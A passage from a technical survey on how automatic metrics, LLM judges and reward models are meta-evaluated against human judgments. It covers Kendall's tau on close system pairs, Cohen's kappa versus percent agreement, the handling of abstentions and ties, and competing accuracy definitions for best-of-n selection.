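|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 1 | 0.840 | 1 |
| BERTScore | 0.770 | 6 | 0.764 | 4 |
| Q_MQM | 0.736 | 7 | 0.719 | 6 |
| COMET-22 | 0.709 | 9 | 0.770 | 4 |

COMET-22 moves from well behind BERTScore to level with it, and from behind Q_MQM to clearly ahead. Both columns use the same formula and human scoring method. COMET-22's lower score is relevant when comparing systems that may have trained on COMET, and its higher score when comparing systems that haven't.

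Kocmi and colleagues found a similar effect in Microsoft's development work. On 246 pairs of a Microsoft system and another company's system, BLEU came tenth of 12 metrics, with an accuracy of 90.7% against COMET's 98.4%. On 161 pairs of successive Microsoft systems, BLEU came first with 99.4%, against 98.1% for COMET. Microsoft's developers had used BLEU to decide which new versions to send for human evaluation, so any good version that BLEU scored too low never entered the data. BLEU's lead over COMET is two pairs, and Kocmi and colleagues note that the preselected pairs may have been easy for every metric. Either way, a team that tests an evaluator on its own past releases will probably overestimate the evaluator it used to choose them.

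### Systems with close scores

Ranking systems correctly is easier in most meta-evaluations than in practice, because the systems tend to vary widely in quality. In practice, researchers usually want to know whether a new system is slightly better than a recent one. *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2022) therefore calculates Kendall's τ using only pairs of systems whose evaluator scores differ by less than a chosen margin.

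They applied this to ROUGE, which counts the word sequences that a summary shares with a reference summary. In the papers they surveyed, new systems improved on earlier ones by an average of 0.5 ROUGE points. On SummEval, ROUGE's τ was 0.45 over all pairs of systems but 0.08 over pairs less than 0.5 points apart. On REALSumm, another summarization dataset, τ fell from 0.73 to 0. BERTScore did better on close pairs. Its τ on SummEval was 0.77 over all pairs and 0.42 over the fifth of pairs that it scored most similarly.

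These figures come from few pairs. SummEval's 16 systems form 120 pairs, and in about 24 of them the two systems score within 0.5 ROUGE points of each other. A τ of 0.08 corresponds to ranking 13 of those 24 pairs correctly and 11 incorrectly. Ranking three more correctly would have raised τ to 0.33.

Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) applied the same method to chatbot evaluators in *The Progress Illusion*. One of these, AlpacaEval 2.0, has a language-model judge compare a model's answers to 805 prompts with a fixed reference model's, and reports how often the model wins. A length-controlled version (LC) corrects for the judge's preference for longer answers. The human ranking came from Chatbot Arena, where users vote between two anonymous models' answers. The margins below roughly match the improvements that recent papers report on each evaluator.

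| Evaluator | τ, all pairs | Margin in points | τ, pairs within the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| LC AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.869 | 2 | 0.196 |
| MixEval-Hard | 0.867 | 2 | 0.076 |
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 0.815 | 2 | 0.319 |
| MixEval | 0.808 | 2 | 0.384 |
| MT-bench | 0.788 | 0.5 | 0.349 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.773 | 2 | 0.207 |

LC AlpacaEval 2.0 orders about 93% of all system pairs correctly but only 60% of the close ones. LC AlpacaEval 2.0 and MixEval-Hard have the highest correlations over all pairs and the lowest over close pairs.

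The drop is more convincing than the new ranking. Each evaluator's own scores determine which pairs count as close, so the rows cover different pairs, and a 2-point gap may not be equivalent on different scales. The ranking also changes with the margin, since LC AlpacaEval 2.0 ranks below the plain version for pairs within 2 points but above it for pairs within 1 point (0.280 versus 0.116).

Some samples are also very small. Xu and colleagues report a τ of 0.455 for pairs within 2 points on WildBench, a similar evaluator that compares each model with three reference models. Their published scores for its 21 models show that this figure comes from 11 pairs, of which WildBench ordered eight correctly and three incorrectly.

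Sampling error causes part of AlpacaEval's trouble with close pairs. If each of 805 prompts gives a win or a loss, a win rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points. A lead of less than 2 points could easily reverse with different prompts, even if the judge never made a mistake. More prompts would reduce this error, but they wouldn't correct a judge that consistently favors the wrong kind of answer.

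### Noise in the human scores

Human scores are also least reliable for systems of similar quality, so a low τ on close pairs may reflect errors in the human ranking. Deutsch, Dror and Roth accept this objection. They write that definitive conclusions could be difficult to reach with so few pairs and perhaps too few human judgments, and they present their figures as the best available estimates.

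It is possible to work out how much noise the objection needs. Suppose that the human and evaluator orders each match the true order with some probability, and that their errors are independent. Then

observed τ = (evaluator's true τ) × (human scores' true τ)

Noise in the human scores therefore pulls every evaluator's τ towards zero. If ROUGE's true τ on close SummEval pairs were still 0.45, the human scores would have to order only 59% of those pairs correctly (a τ of about 0.18) to produce the observed 0.08. That isn't impossible with 100 rated summaries per system.

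The Microsoft data provide better evidence because they include 541 pairs that were fairly close but that people could still tell apart, with human p-values between 0.001 and 0.05. BLEU's accuracy fell from 94.6% on pairs with a clearer human difference to 74.3% on these, while COMET's fell from 99.2% to 90.6%. Even if the human order were wrong for 5% of the 541 pairs, BLEU's true accuracy on them would be only about 77%, so noise in the human scores can't explain most of its drop. These are translation metrics from 2021, so the result may not hold for chatbot judges.

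Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis of AlpacaEval with 20 reference models and found similar drops, so the result doesn't depend on one reference model. But all 20 versions used the same Chatbot Arena ranking, so any errors in that ranking affected them all. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that other researchers have questioned the ranking's reliability.

More human scores would help most for pairs of systems that are hard to separate. Deutsch, Dror and Roth suggest asking people to compare similar systems directly, instead of rating many systems of very different quality. They also recommend that anyone proposing a new metric report its correlation at several margins, so that users can see how much to trust an improvement of a given size.

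### Current practice at WMT

WMT adopted SPA as its official system-level statistic in 2024 and used it again in 2025. For single segments, the 2025 task used acc_eq with tie calibration, comparing only translations of the same segment.

Many other evaluators changed places between the two levels, as GPT-4.1 and YiSi-1 did. Claude 4 had a higher SPA than BLEU (0.833 against 0.770) but a much lower segment-level accuracy (0.352 against 0.543). Lavie and colleagues suggest several possible reasons why older metrics did so well in 2025, including harder source texts, longer segments and a wider range of languages, and call for further analysis.

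Tie calibration may be another reason. The 2025 task included a sentinel evaluator that saw only the source text, so it should have given every translation of a segment the same score. Its accuracy of 0.193 suggests that only about a fifth of the human pairs were ties. Perrella and colleagues found that when human ties are this scarce, tie calibration can put evaluators with coarse scores at a disadvantage. Language-model judges often give round numbers, which makes their scores coarse. Averaging over segments removes most of this disadvantage at the system level. Nobody seems to have tested how much of Claude 4's low segment-level accuracy is due to tie calibration.

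For 2026, WMT (2026) announced that it would again evaluate scores at both levels, but its task description doesn't name the statistics. A separate task, in which evaluators mark errors, uses its own statistic, which pairs each predicted error with at most one human-marked error and measures how many characters they share. Minor errors get a quarter of the weight of major ones.

By default, WMT also enters error-marking results in the scoring task. It computes each score by subtracting 10 points from 100 for each major error and 2.5 for each minor one, with a minimum of 0. This allows only 41 different scores, so the treatment of ties could strongly affect how error-marking evaluators rank on single segments.

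## Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa for judges that give verdicts

Many language-model judges give verdicts instead of scores. They decide whether an answer passes a criterion, for example, or which of two answers is better. Researchers usually compare these verdicts with human ones using percent agreement or Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. The choice of statistic can change how the judges rank, and so can the rule for handling ties.

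### The two-by-two table

Suppose a person and a judge each decide whether 100 answers pass a criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch work through this case:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passes | 40 (TP) | 10 (FN) | 50 |
| Human fails | 20 (FP) | 30 (TN) | 50 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The judge matches the human on the true positives (TP) and true negatives (TN). It wrongly fails 10 answers (false negatives, FN) and wrongly passes 20 (false positives, FP). Percent agreement is the share of matches:

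p_o = (TP + TN) / N = 0.70

A judge that passed 60% of answers at random would also match the human fairly often. Both would pass an answer with probability 0.5 × 0.6 and both would fail it with probability 0.5 × 0.4, so the agreement expected by chance, p_e, is 0.50. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the distance from chance to perfect agreement the judge covers:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.70 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.40

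The phi coefficient measures the association between the two sets of verdicts:

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FN)(FP + TN)(TP + FP)(FN + TN)]

Here it is 1,000/√(50 × 50 × 60 × 40), or 0.41.

### Five names for one number

If you code a pass as 1 and a fail as 0, Pearson's r equals φ. Spearman's ρ gives the same value, because ranking zeros and ones only replaces them with two other numbers in the same order, which doesn't change Pearson's r. The Matthews correlation coefficient, common in machine learning, is another name for φ.

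Kendall's τ_b is calculated from pairs of answers. A pair is concordant if the human and the judge both pass one answer and both fail the other, so C = TP × TN = 1,200. It is discordant if the human passes only one and the judge passes only the other, so D = FP × FN = 200. The human gives different verdicts to the two answers in 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs, and the judge does so in 60 × 40 = 2,400. This makes τ_b equal to 1,000/√(2,500 × 2,400), which is 0.41 again. On the same table, τ_a is 0.20 and τ_13 is 0.71.

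A paper that reports Pearson, Spearman and Kendall correlations for pass/fail verdicts may therefore appear to have three pieces of evidence when it has one. Rao and Callison-Burch advise reporting at most one of the five. But their survey of 24 papers lists no clear case of this mistake. They classify 11 of the papers as mainly about graded scores, seven about pairwise preferences and three about binary verdicts. The papers that report several correlations do so for graded scores, for which the coefficients differ.

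### Judges that are too lenient or too strict

Kappa has the same numerator as φ, apart from a factor of 2, but a different denominator. Let A be the number of human passes times the number of judge fails (50 × 40 = 2,000), and let B be the number of human fails times the number of judge passes (50 × 60 = 3,000). Then

κ = 2(TP × TN − FP × FN) / (A + B)

φ = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √(AB)

so κ/φ is the geometric mean of A and B divided by their arithmetic mean. This ratio can't exceed 1, and it equals 1 only if A = B, which happens when the judge and the human pass the same number of answers. Kappa is therefore closer to zero than φ whenever the judge is more lenient or stricter than the human. In the example the ratio is 0.98, because 60 passes is close to 50.

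Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, object that kappa still doesn't penalize this mismatch enough. Kappa calculates chance agreement from each side's own pass rate, so it treats part of the difference between them as given. They prefer Scott's pi, which uses the average of the two pass rates for both sides. A second imaginary judge, which passes only 20 answers but is right about all of them, shows how much this matters:

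| | Lenient judge | Strict judge |
|---|---|---|
| Answers passed (human: 50) | 60 | 20 |
| TP, FN, FP, TN | 40, 10, 20, 30 | 20, 30, 0, 50 |
| Percent agreement | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Phi | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Scott's pi | 0.39 | 0.34 |

The strict judge wins on phi, ties on kappa and loses on pi. Phi suits a team that can correct the strictness later, for example by lowering a pass mark. Kappa or pi is better if the team will use the verdicts as they stand.

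None of these statistics shows whether a judge is too lenient or too strict. A judge that wrongly passed 10 answers and wrongly failed 20 would get the same four values as the lenient judge. Rao and Callison-Burch therefore recommend publishing the table itself, or at least precision (the share of the judge's passes that are right) and recall (the share of the human's passes that the judge also passes).

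Thakur and colleagues found a reversal in real data. They had 11 language models and two string-matching rules mark nine models' answers to 400 trivia questions. By percent agreement, the worst judge was a rule that passes only answers identical to a reference answer. By pi, the worst was Gemma 2B, a small language model. (One of their appendices prints kappa's formula under pi's name, so it is not certain which of the two they calculated.)

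They also found that a judge can be poor at individual verdicts and still rank models well. A rule that passes any answer containing a reference answer had a pi of 0.64, against 0.88 for Llama 3 70B. But its ranking of the nine models had a Spearman correlation of 0.99 with the human ranking, higher than Llama 3 70B's. Its mistakes were similar for every model, so they hardly affected the order. With nine models, swapping two adjacent models lowers the correlation by only 0.02, so the best rankings differed very little.

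### When one verdict is much more common

Percent agreement is least informative when nearly all the human verdicts are the same. Suppose a person flags 10 of 100 answers as containing an error. One judge flags none, while another flags the same 10 plus 12 that the person did not flag.

| | Never flags | Flags 22 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.57 |
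| PABAK | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.84 |

The judge that finds no errors scores higher on percent agreement, but the one that finds them all scores higher on kappa. Kappa can therefore be low even when percent agreement is high, which statisticians call the kappa paradox. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR*, a 2026 benchmark for coding agents, attributes slightly negative kappas on two rare kinds of violation to this paradox. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports percent agreement alongside kappa because of the paradox.

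*Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) reports agreement among its human annotators with PABAK and Gwet's AC1 instead of Cohen's kappa. PABAK, or prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa, is 2p_o − 1 for two labels, so it always ranks judges in the same order as percent agreement. AC1 sets chance agreement at 2q(1 − q), where q is the average share of answers flagged, so chance agreement is small when flags are rare. Either may be reasonable for checking that annotators reached a consensus, but in the example above both give the top rank to the judge that never flags anything.

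A gap between percent agreement and kappa doesn't by itself show that the labels are skewed. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found kappas from 0.59 to 0.88 in 10 studies. One study had agreement of 0.80 and a kappa of 0.59, which the review attributes to one category being dominant. But those figures imply a chance agreement of 0.51, about what two equally common labels would give.

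Pooling different criteria can inflate kappa, much as pooling different items can inflate a correlation. Rao and Callison-Burch imagine a judge with a kappa of 0.9 on an easy criterion that 80% of answers meet, and 0.2 on a hard one that 5% meet. They put the pooled kappa near 0.85, although the average of the two is 0.55. The effect can be even larger. A judge that gave random verdicts, but passed the right share of answers on each criterion, would have a kappa of zero on both criteria and about 0.58 on the pooled verdicts.

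### Abstentions and ties

Some judges can answer "cannot assess". Rao and Callison-Burch describe three ways to handle such abstentions and apply them to one table of 100 verdicts, in which the human and the judge each abstain on 20 items, 10 of them the same:

| Treatment | Items counted | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude any item on which either side abstains | 70 | 0.71 | 0.42 |
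| Count an abstention as "not met" | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 |
| Keep "cannot assess" as a third label | 100 | 0.60 | 0.37 |

Excluding abstentions shows how well the judge does only on items where both it and the human give a verdict. This matches its quality on all items only if abstaining is unrelated to difficulty, which is unlikely. Counting abstentions as "not met" discards the information the extra label was meant to provide. Keeping three labels preserves that information but requires deciding whether confusing "met" with "cannot assess" is as bad as confusing "met" with "not met".

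The treatment of abstentions can change which judge scores higher. Suppose people pass half of 100 answers. One judge abstains on 40 answers (20 passes and 20 fails) and matches the human verdict on 54 of the other 60. A second judge never abstains and matches on 80. The first judge leads by 90% to 80% if abstentions are excluded, but trails by 74% to 80% if they count as fails and by 54% to 80% if they count as a separate label. For this reason, Rao and Callison-Burch recommend reporting coverage, the share of items with a verdict, alongside any figure that excludes abstentions.

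Ties in pairwise comparisons work the same way, as in the MT-Bench data. Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 and Claude-v1 with the majority vote of human experts on answers to the first question in each conversation. They counted a judge's verdict as a tie if swapping the order of the two answers changed it.

| Judge | Agreement without ties | Comparisons | Agreement with ties | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
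| Claude-v1 | 86% | 414 | 55% | 820 |
| GPT-4 | 85% | 546 | 67% | 821 |

Claude-v1's one-point lead is well within sampling noise, but GPT-4's 12-point lead is about five standard errors. Dropping ties removes the many comparisons on which Claude-v1 changed its verdict and leaves only those on which it was consistent.

### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) made the largest comparison of percent agreement and kappa for judges in *Reliability without Validity*. In March and April 2026, they ran 21 language models as judges and collected about 541,000 judgments. They used 2,391 comparisons from MT-Bench, 2,981 from RewardBench, and 350 from JudgeBench, where one answer is objectively correct. Their "exact match" is percent agreement, excluding comparisons the human called a tie.

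These are some of their results, with ranks among the 21 judges:

| Benchmark | Judge | Exact match | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.851 (1st) | 0.484 (4th) |
| MT-Bench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.849 (2nd) | 0.511 (1st) |
| MT-Bench | Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.843 (6th) | 0.440 (13th) |
| MT-Bench | GPT-4.1 | 0.830 (14th) | 0.451 (9th) |
| JudgeBench | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.964 (1st) | 0.841 (2nd) |
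| JudgeBench | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.956 (2nd) | 0.875 (1st) |

Norman and colleagues give no confidence intervals because they scored each benchmark in full. This is fair if only those items matter, but anyone choosing a judge for new work needs to allow for sampling noise.

Two judges that see the same items differ in agreement only because of items where exactly one of them matches the human verdict. If these make up a share q of n items, the standard error of the difference is roughly √(q/n). The paper doesn't report q, but if it is 10% to 15% on MT-Bench, a difference in exact match needs to be about 0.015 to be distinguishable from noise. For kappa, dividing by 1 − p_e raises this threshold to about 0.025.

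By these standards, Claude Sonnet 4's fall from sixth on exact match to 13th on kappa is not convincing. It leads the seven judges that overtake it by 0.002 to 0.014 on exact match and trails them by 0.001 to 0.025 on kappa, so none of them is both clearly behind it on the first measure and clearly ahead on the second. The contrast with Gemini 3.1 Pro is better supported. The two judges differ by only 0.006 on exact match but by 0.071 on kappa, and the kappa gap would be about three standard errors even if their mistakes were unrelated.

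Judges' ranks change more between benchmarks than between statistics. Llama 3.3 70B ranks fifth by kappa on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, whereas no judge moves more than seven places between exact match and kappa on the same benchmark. Consistency is also a poor guide to a judge's quality. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its verdicts on MT-Bench (test-retest reliability of 0.992), but it had the strongest preference for answers in one position of any judge in the study.

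### Why kappa is so much lower on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa is 34 to 41 percentage points below its exact match. Norman and colleagues call this "kappa deflation". They attribute it to the balance among the labels A, B and tie, which they say raises chance agreement to about one third.

The arithmetic doesn't support this. The gap between percent agreement and kappa is

p_o − κ = (1 − p_o) × p_e / (1 − p_e)

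If chance agreement (p_e) is one third, kappa is lower than exact match by half the judge's error rate. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, with an exact match of 0.849, the difference would be 7.5 points, giving a kappa of about 0.77 instead of the reported 0.511. A kappa of 0.511 would require chance agreement of 0.69, which is possible only if one label is far more common than the others. When the judge and the human use the labels at similar rates, chance agreement is lowest if the labels are balanced.

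A better explanation is that the two columns cover different comparisons, with exact match leaving out human ties and kappa probably keeping them. This is an inference, because the paper's appendix lists MT-Bench's labels as A, B and tie but doesn't state which comparisons go into kappa, but the numbers fit it well. If chance agreement is one third, the reported kappas of 0.376 to 0.511 correspond to judges matching 58% to 67% of human verdicts when ties count. Zheng and colleagues found 66% for GPT-4 with ties and 85% without them. On this reading, ties account for about 17 points of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34-point gap, and the correction for chance accounts for about 16.

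This may also explain why Claude Sonnet 4 ranks lower by kappa. Norman and colleagues also report Krippendorff's alpha, which for two raters is almost identical to Scott's pi, so it falls below kappa when the judge and the human use the labels at different rates. On MT-Bench, alpha is 0.017 below kappa for Claude Sonnet 4 but only 0.005 below for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Sonnet 4 had almost no preference for either position, so it most likely differed from the human in how often it called a tie.

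The gap between exact match and kappa is smaller on the other benchmarks, averaging 23.7 points on JudgeBench and 10.2 on RewardBench. Norman and colleagues attribute this to imbalanced labels. But they randomized the order of answers on RewardBench, so A and B should each be correct about half the time. With two balanced labels, p_e is 0.5 and the gap equals the error rate. The average error rate was 20.9% on JudgeBench and 8.8% on RewardBench, which accounts for most of the gap on both and suggests that the gap is smaller mainly because the judges make fewer mistakes.

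The remainder points to missing verdicts. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro's exact match of 0.964 can't be a share of all 350 comparisons, since 337 correct verdicts would give 0.963 and 338 would give 0.966. JudgeBench's labels always name a correct answer, so the omitted comparisons are probably ones where the judge called a tie or gave no usable verdict. If kappa keeps those comparisons and the labels are evenly split, the published figures imply roughly the following:

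| Judge | No winner given | Correct among the rest | Correct among all 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 17 | 321 of 333 (96.4%) | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 7 | 328 of 343 (95.6%) | 93.7% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro was right slightly more often when it picked a winner, but Claude Opus 4.6 picked the right winner in more comparisons overall. The reversal therefore comes from how missing verdicts are treated, not from the correction for chance. It is also fragile, because Claude Opus 4.6's lead of about seven comparisons would exceed sampling noise only if the two judges failed on nearly the same comparisons.

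### Correlation and kappa for 54 judges

Kappa can also give a different result from correlation when verdicts have a natural order. In *Judge's Verdict*, Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025) had 54 language models score 1,994 answers against reference answers, on a scale of 0 (wrong), 0.5 (partly right) and 1 (right). Three people scored each answer on the same scale. Thirty-six judges passed the first test, which required a Pearson correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score.

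A judge can be consistently too harsh and still correlate highly with people. Han and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low, which has a correlation of 0.95 but a kappa of only 0.45. They therefore added a second test, which compared each judge's average kappa with the three human raters to the raters' kappas with one another. Judges less than one standard deviation from the human average counted as "human-like", and those more than one standard deviation above it as "super-consistent". Of the 36 judges, 23 were human-like, four were super-consistent and nine failed.

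Han and colleagues' results only weakly support their conclusion that correlation alone is not enough. The nine of the 36 judges that failed on kappa all had correlations of 0.823 or less, while the 27 that passed all had 0.826 or more. Raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would therefore have selected the same 27 judges without kappa. The number that pass also depends on the cut-off for kappa, ranging from 18 at half a standard deviation to 33 at 1.96 standard deviations.

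Correlation and kappa do diverge among weaker judges. Qwen2.5-7B and Nemotron-mini-4B have almost the same correlation (0.670 and 0.671), but their kappas are 0.532 and 0.615. Gemma 3 1B has a lower correlation than Qwen2.5-7B (0.614) but a higher kappa (0.560). The difference in correlation between Gemma and Qwen is about three standard errors, but the difference in their kappas may be noise.

The "super-consistent" label also needs caution. The four judges' kappas run from 0.804 to 0.813, against an average of 0.801 between people, and the standard error of a kappa near 0.8 is roughly 0.01 with this many answers. Han and colleagues suggest that these judges may be more reliable than people, or may be ignoring subtleties on which people reasonably disagree. But a judge needs no special ability to agree with people more than they agree with each other. In an example from Zheng and colleagues,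 three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs of people agrees, but a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

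## Accuracy definitions for reward models and best-of-n selection

Reward models output numbers, but most benchmarks grade them on accuracy, meaning how often they score the right answer above the wrong ones. Accuracy has several definitions, and which of two reward models ranks higher can depend on the definition used. Accuracy also doesn't show how much a team gains from best-of-n selection, where an evaluator picks one of several answers to a prompt.

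### Five definitions

The last column shows what random scores would achieve on average.

| Measure | What counts as success | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pair accuracy | The chosen answer scores above the rejected one | 50% |
| Best-of-four accuracy | The correct answer scores above three incorrect ones | 25% |
| All correct above all incorrect | The lowest-scoring correct answer is above the highest-scoring incorrect one | 17% with two of each |
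| Full-ranking accuracy | Every answer is in its proper place | 17% for three answers, 4% for four |
| Kendall's τ on a preference graph | The ranking agrees with the known preferences (partial credit) | 0 |

The preference graph is for answers that people can only partly rank. *IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) collected up to eight answers to each of 842 instructions and checked which of its constraints each answer met. One answer counts as better than another only if it meets every constraint that the other meets and at least one more. If one answer keeps to the word limit but gets the tone wrong, and another does the reverse, the graph records no preference between them. The average graph has 7.1 answers and 10.9 preferences, about half of the possible pairs. Gemini 3 Pro's rankings had a τ_b of 0.609, compared with 0.755 for people, and no dedicated reward model exceeded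 0.2.

Wen and colleagues also measured how well judges find individual violated constraints, using the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Llama 3.1 8B beat Qwen 2.5 72B on this measure (0.297 to 0.251), but its τ_b was about half as high (0.089 to 0.181).

A small example shows how pair accuracy and best-of-four accuracy can disagree. Two imaginary reward models score four answers to each of two questions:

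| Question | Answer | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of Australia | Canberra (correct) | 7 | 9 |
| | Sydney | 8 | 6 |
| | Melbourne | 4 | 5 |
| | Perth | 2 | 3 |
| Capital of Canada | Ottawa (correct) | 6 | 2 |
| | Toronto | 9 | 7 |
| | Montreal | 5 | 6 |
| | Vancouver | 3 | 4 |

Pairing each correct answer with its three incorrect ones gives six pairs. Model A ranks four of them correctly and model B ranks three, so A leads on pairwise accuracy by 67% to 50%. But B leads on best-of-four accuracy by 50% to 0%, because it scores the correct answer highest on one of the two questions and A does so on neither. Model A would be better for discarding the worst answers but useless for picking the best one.

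When each prompt has one correct and three incorrect answers, a reward model with pair accuracy p can have any best-of-four accuracy from 3p − 2 (or zero, if that is negative) up to p. The lower limit applies when the model still ranks two of the three pairs correctly on every prompt it fails. At a pair accuracy of 70%, best-of-four accuracy could be anywhere from 10% to 70%.

### How RewardBench 2 combines its scores

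*RewardBench 2* has 1,865 prompts in six domains. Five domains (factuality, precise instruction following, math, safety and focus) use best-of-four accuracy. The sixth, Ties, has 102 questions that each have several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow".

The Ties score combines two tests: whether every correct answer scores above every incorrect one, and whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Suppose a reward model gives red 8, green 7.5, violet 6 and brown 5, and only brown is incorrect. The model passes the first test but fails the second, because violet leads brown by only 1 point while red leads violet by 2. A chatbot trained on these scores would gain more reward by switching from violet to red than from brown to violet.

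The overall score is the plain average of the six domains, so each Ties question counts nearly five times as much as each of the 495 focus prompts. In the published ranking, Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B came sixth with an average of 78.4, but it would be third without Ties, where it scored 72.9. Some of the leads involved are about a point, which is within sampling noise, but on Ties it trails LMUnit-Llama3.1-70B, one of the models it would overtake, by 18 points, which is too large a gap for sampling noise to explain.

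Language-model judges often give several answers the same rating, so scoring them requires a rule for ties. *RewardBench 2* gives half a point if the correct answer ties with one other for first place, a third if it ties with two, and a quarter if all four tie. A judge that rates everything 7 out of 10 therefore scores 25%, the same as guessing. It would score zero under a rule that requires the correct answer to be rated strictly higher than the rest.

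### Reward models that change rank

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) uses the strict rule. Its benchmark has 1,097 sets of four answers in different styles, with prompts written so that exactly one answer fits. For example, one prompt asks for a definition of armed robbery for a legal document, and another asks for an explanation for teenagers.

Changing from pair accuracy to best-of-four accuracy barely affected the ranking of the 24 evaluators. Only four of the 276 pairs of evaluators swapped order, and the two evaluators in each of those pairs were adjacent in the ranking. One swap changed first place, as Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B led Qwen3-235B by 69.97% to 69.77% on pair accuracy but trailed it by 49.16% to 49.27% on best-of-four accuracy. Neither difference is meaningful.

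If a model's results on the three pairs were independent, a pair accuracy of 70% would give a best-of-four accuracy of 0.7³, or 34%. The leaders reached 49% because all three comparisons depend on the correct answer's score, so a model tends to get them right or wrong together. As long as most evaluators make mistakes in this way, the two definitions will usually agree.

The rule about ties had a larger effect. Llama 3.1 8B, rating each answer separately from 1 to 10, scored 30.0% on pairs and 9.6% on best-of-four. Both accuracies are far below chance, almost certainly because Zhou and Li count every tie as an error. Qwen2.5-7B scored 43.8% on pairs with the same kind of rating, but 66.8% when its score was the probability it gave to "yes" when asked whether the answer was good. Probabilities rarely tie, so part of that 23-point gap comes from the rule about ties.

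Rank changes are more common in *DeepResearch RewardBench* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), which tests evaluators on 138 sets of three long research reports and 33 sets of four. For each set, it records whether the evaluator picked the best report and whether it ranked all the reports correctly.

| Evaluator | Best of three | All three ranked | Best of four | All four ranked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
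| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 83.3% | 70.3% | 87.9% | 48.5% |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 84.8% | 66.7% | 78.8% | 60.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.3% | 70.3% | 81.3% | 31.3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | 50.7% | 37.0% | 54.5% | 36.4% |

With four reports, Qwen's Thinking version is better than the Instruct version at picking the best report but worse at ranking them all. With three reports, the opposite is true. This suggests the reversal is noise, as does the small size of the differences with four reports, which are only three and four sets. The contrast between Gemini 2.5 Flash and RM-Mistral-7B is a little stronger. Gemini's 27-point lead at picking the best of four is about 2.4 standard errors, but it does no better at ranking all four.

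GPT-4.1 fell furthest, from first place on pairs (91.9%) to 11th of 19 at picking the best of three (60.1%). The drop is too large to be noise, but the new definition of accuracy may not be the cause, because the sets contain different reports and the judge has to read three long documents at once instead of two.

### How much selection improves the answers

A wrong choice matters little if the chosen answer is nearly as good as the best one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, therefore measures the recovery rate, which is the share of the possible improvement over random choice that a judge achieves:

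recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

Each quality is an average over prompts. In one of Landesberg's examples, four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random pick averages 0.7425, so a judge that ties all four has a recovery of zero. A judge that swapped only the top two would order five of the six pairs correctly, but its recovery would be (0.70 − 0.7425)/(0.90 − 0.7425), or −27%. A judge that swapped only the last two would fail a full-ranking test but still have a recovery of 100%, because it would pick the best answer.

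The main experiment used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, with four answers each. Two answers came from Llama 3.3 70B with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from the larger Llama 405B. GPT-5 scored each answer separately from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with the dataset's reference scores. The study assumes the reference scores are correct, so its results depend on their accuracy.

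| Measure | Result | Guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled Pearson correlation | 0.47 | 0 |
| Correlation within prompts | 0.27 | 0 |
| Best answer picked | 31.6% | about 25% |
| Recovery | 21.0% | 0% |

The 95% confidence interval for recovery runs from 18.9% to 23.3%. A team that saw only the correlation of 0.47 might well use GPT-5 to choose between answers, and would get about a fifth of the available benefit.

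The pooled figure is higher mainly because of differences between prompts, which made up 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference scores. By the earlier formula for pooled correlations, comparisons within prompts contributed only about 0.06 of the 0.47. The pooled correlation would still have been about 0.41 if GPT-5 had ordered the answers to each prompt at random, and only 0.63 if it had scored them perfectly relative to each other.

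Another of Landesberg's tests shows the same thing without relying on a formula. Isotonic calibration adjusts a judge's scores to match reference scores more closely but never reverses the order of two answers. Across five judges, it raised the pooled correlation by an average of 23% and lowered recovery by 0.3 percentage points.

Recovery depends heavily on the answers available. When Landesberg added a deliberately bad answer to each prompt's original four, GPT-5's pooled correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82 and its recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. Avoiding the bad answer was easy and made up much of the possible gain, so recovery rose even though GPT-5 was no better at comparing the original four. A recovery rate is therefore useful only if the test answers resemble those the judge will evaluate in practice.

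### How ties change the result

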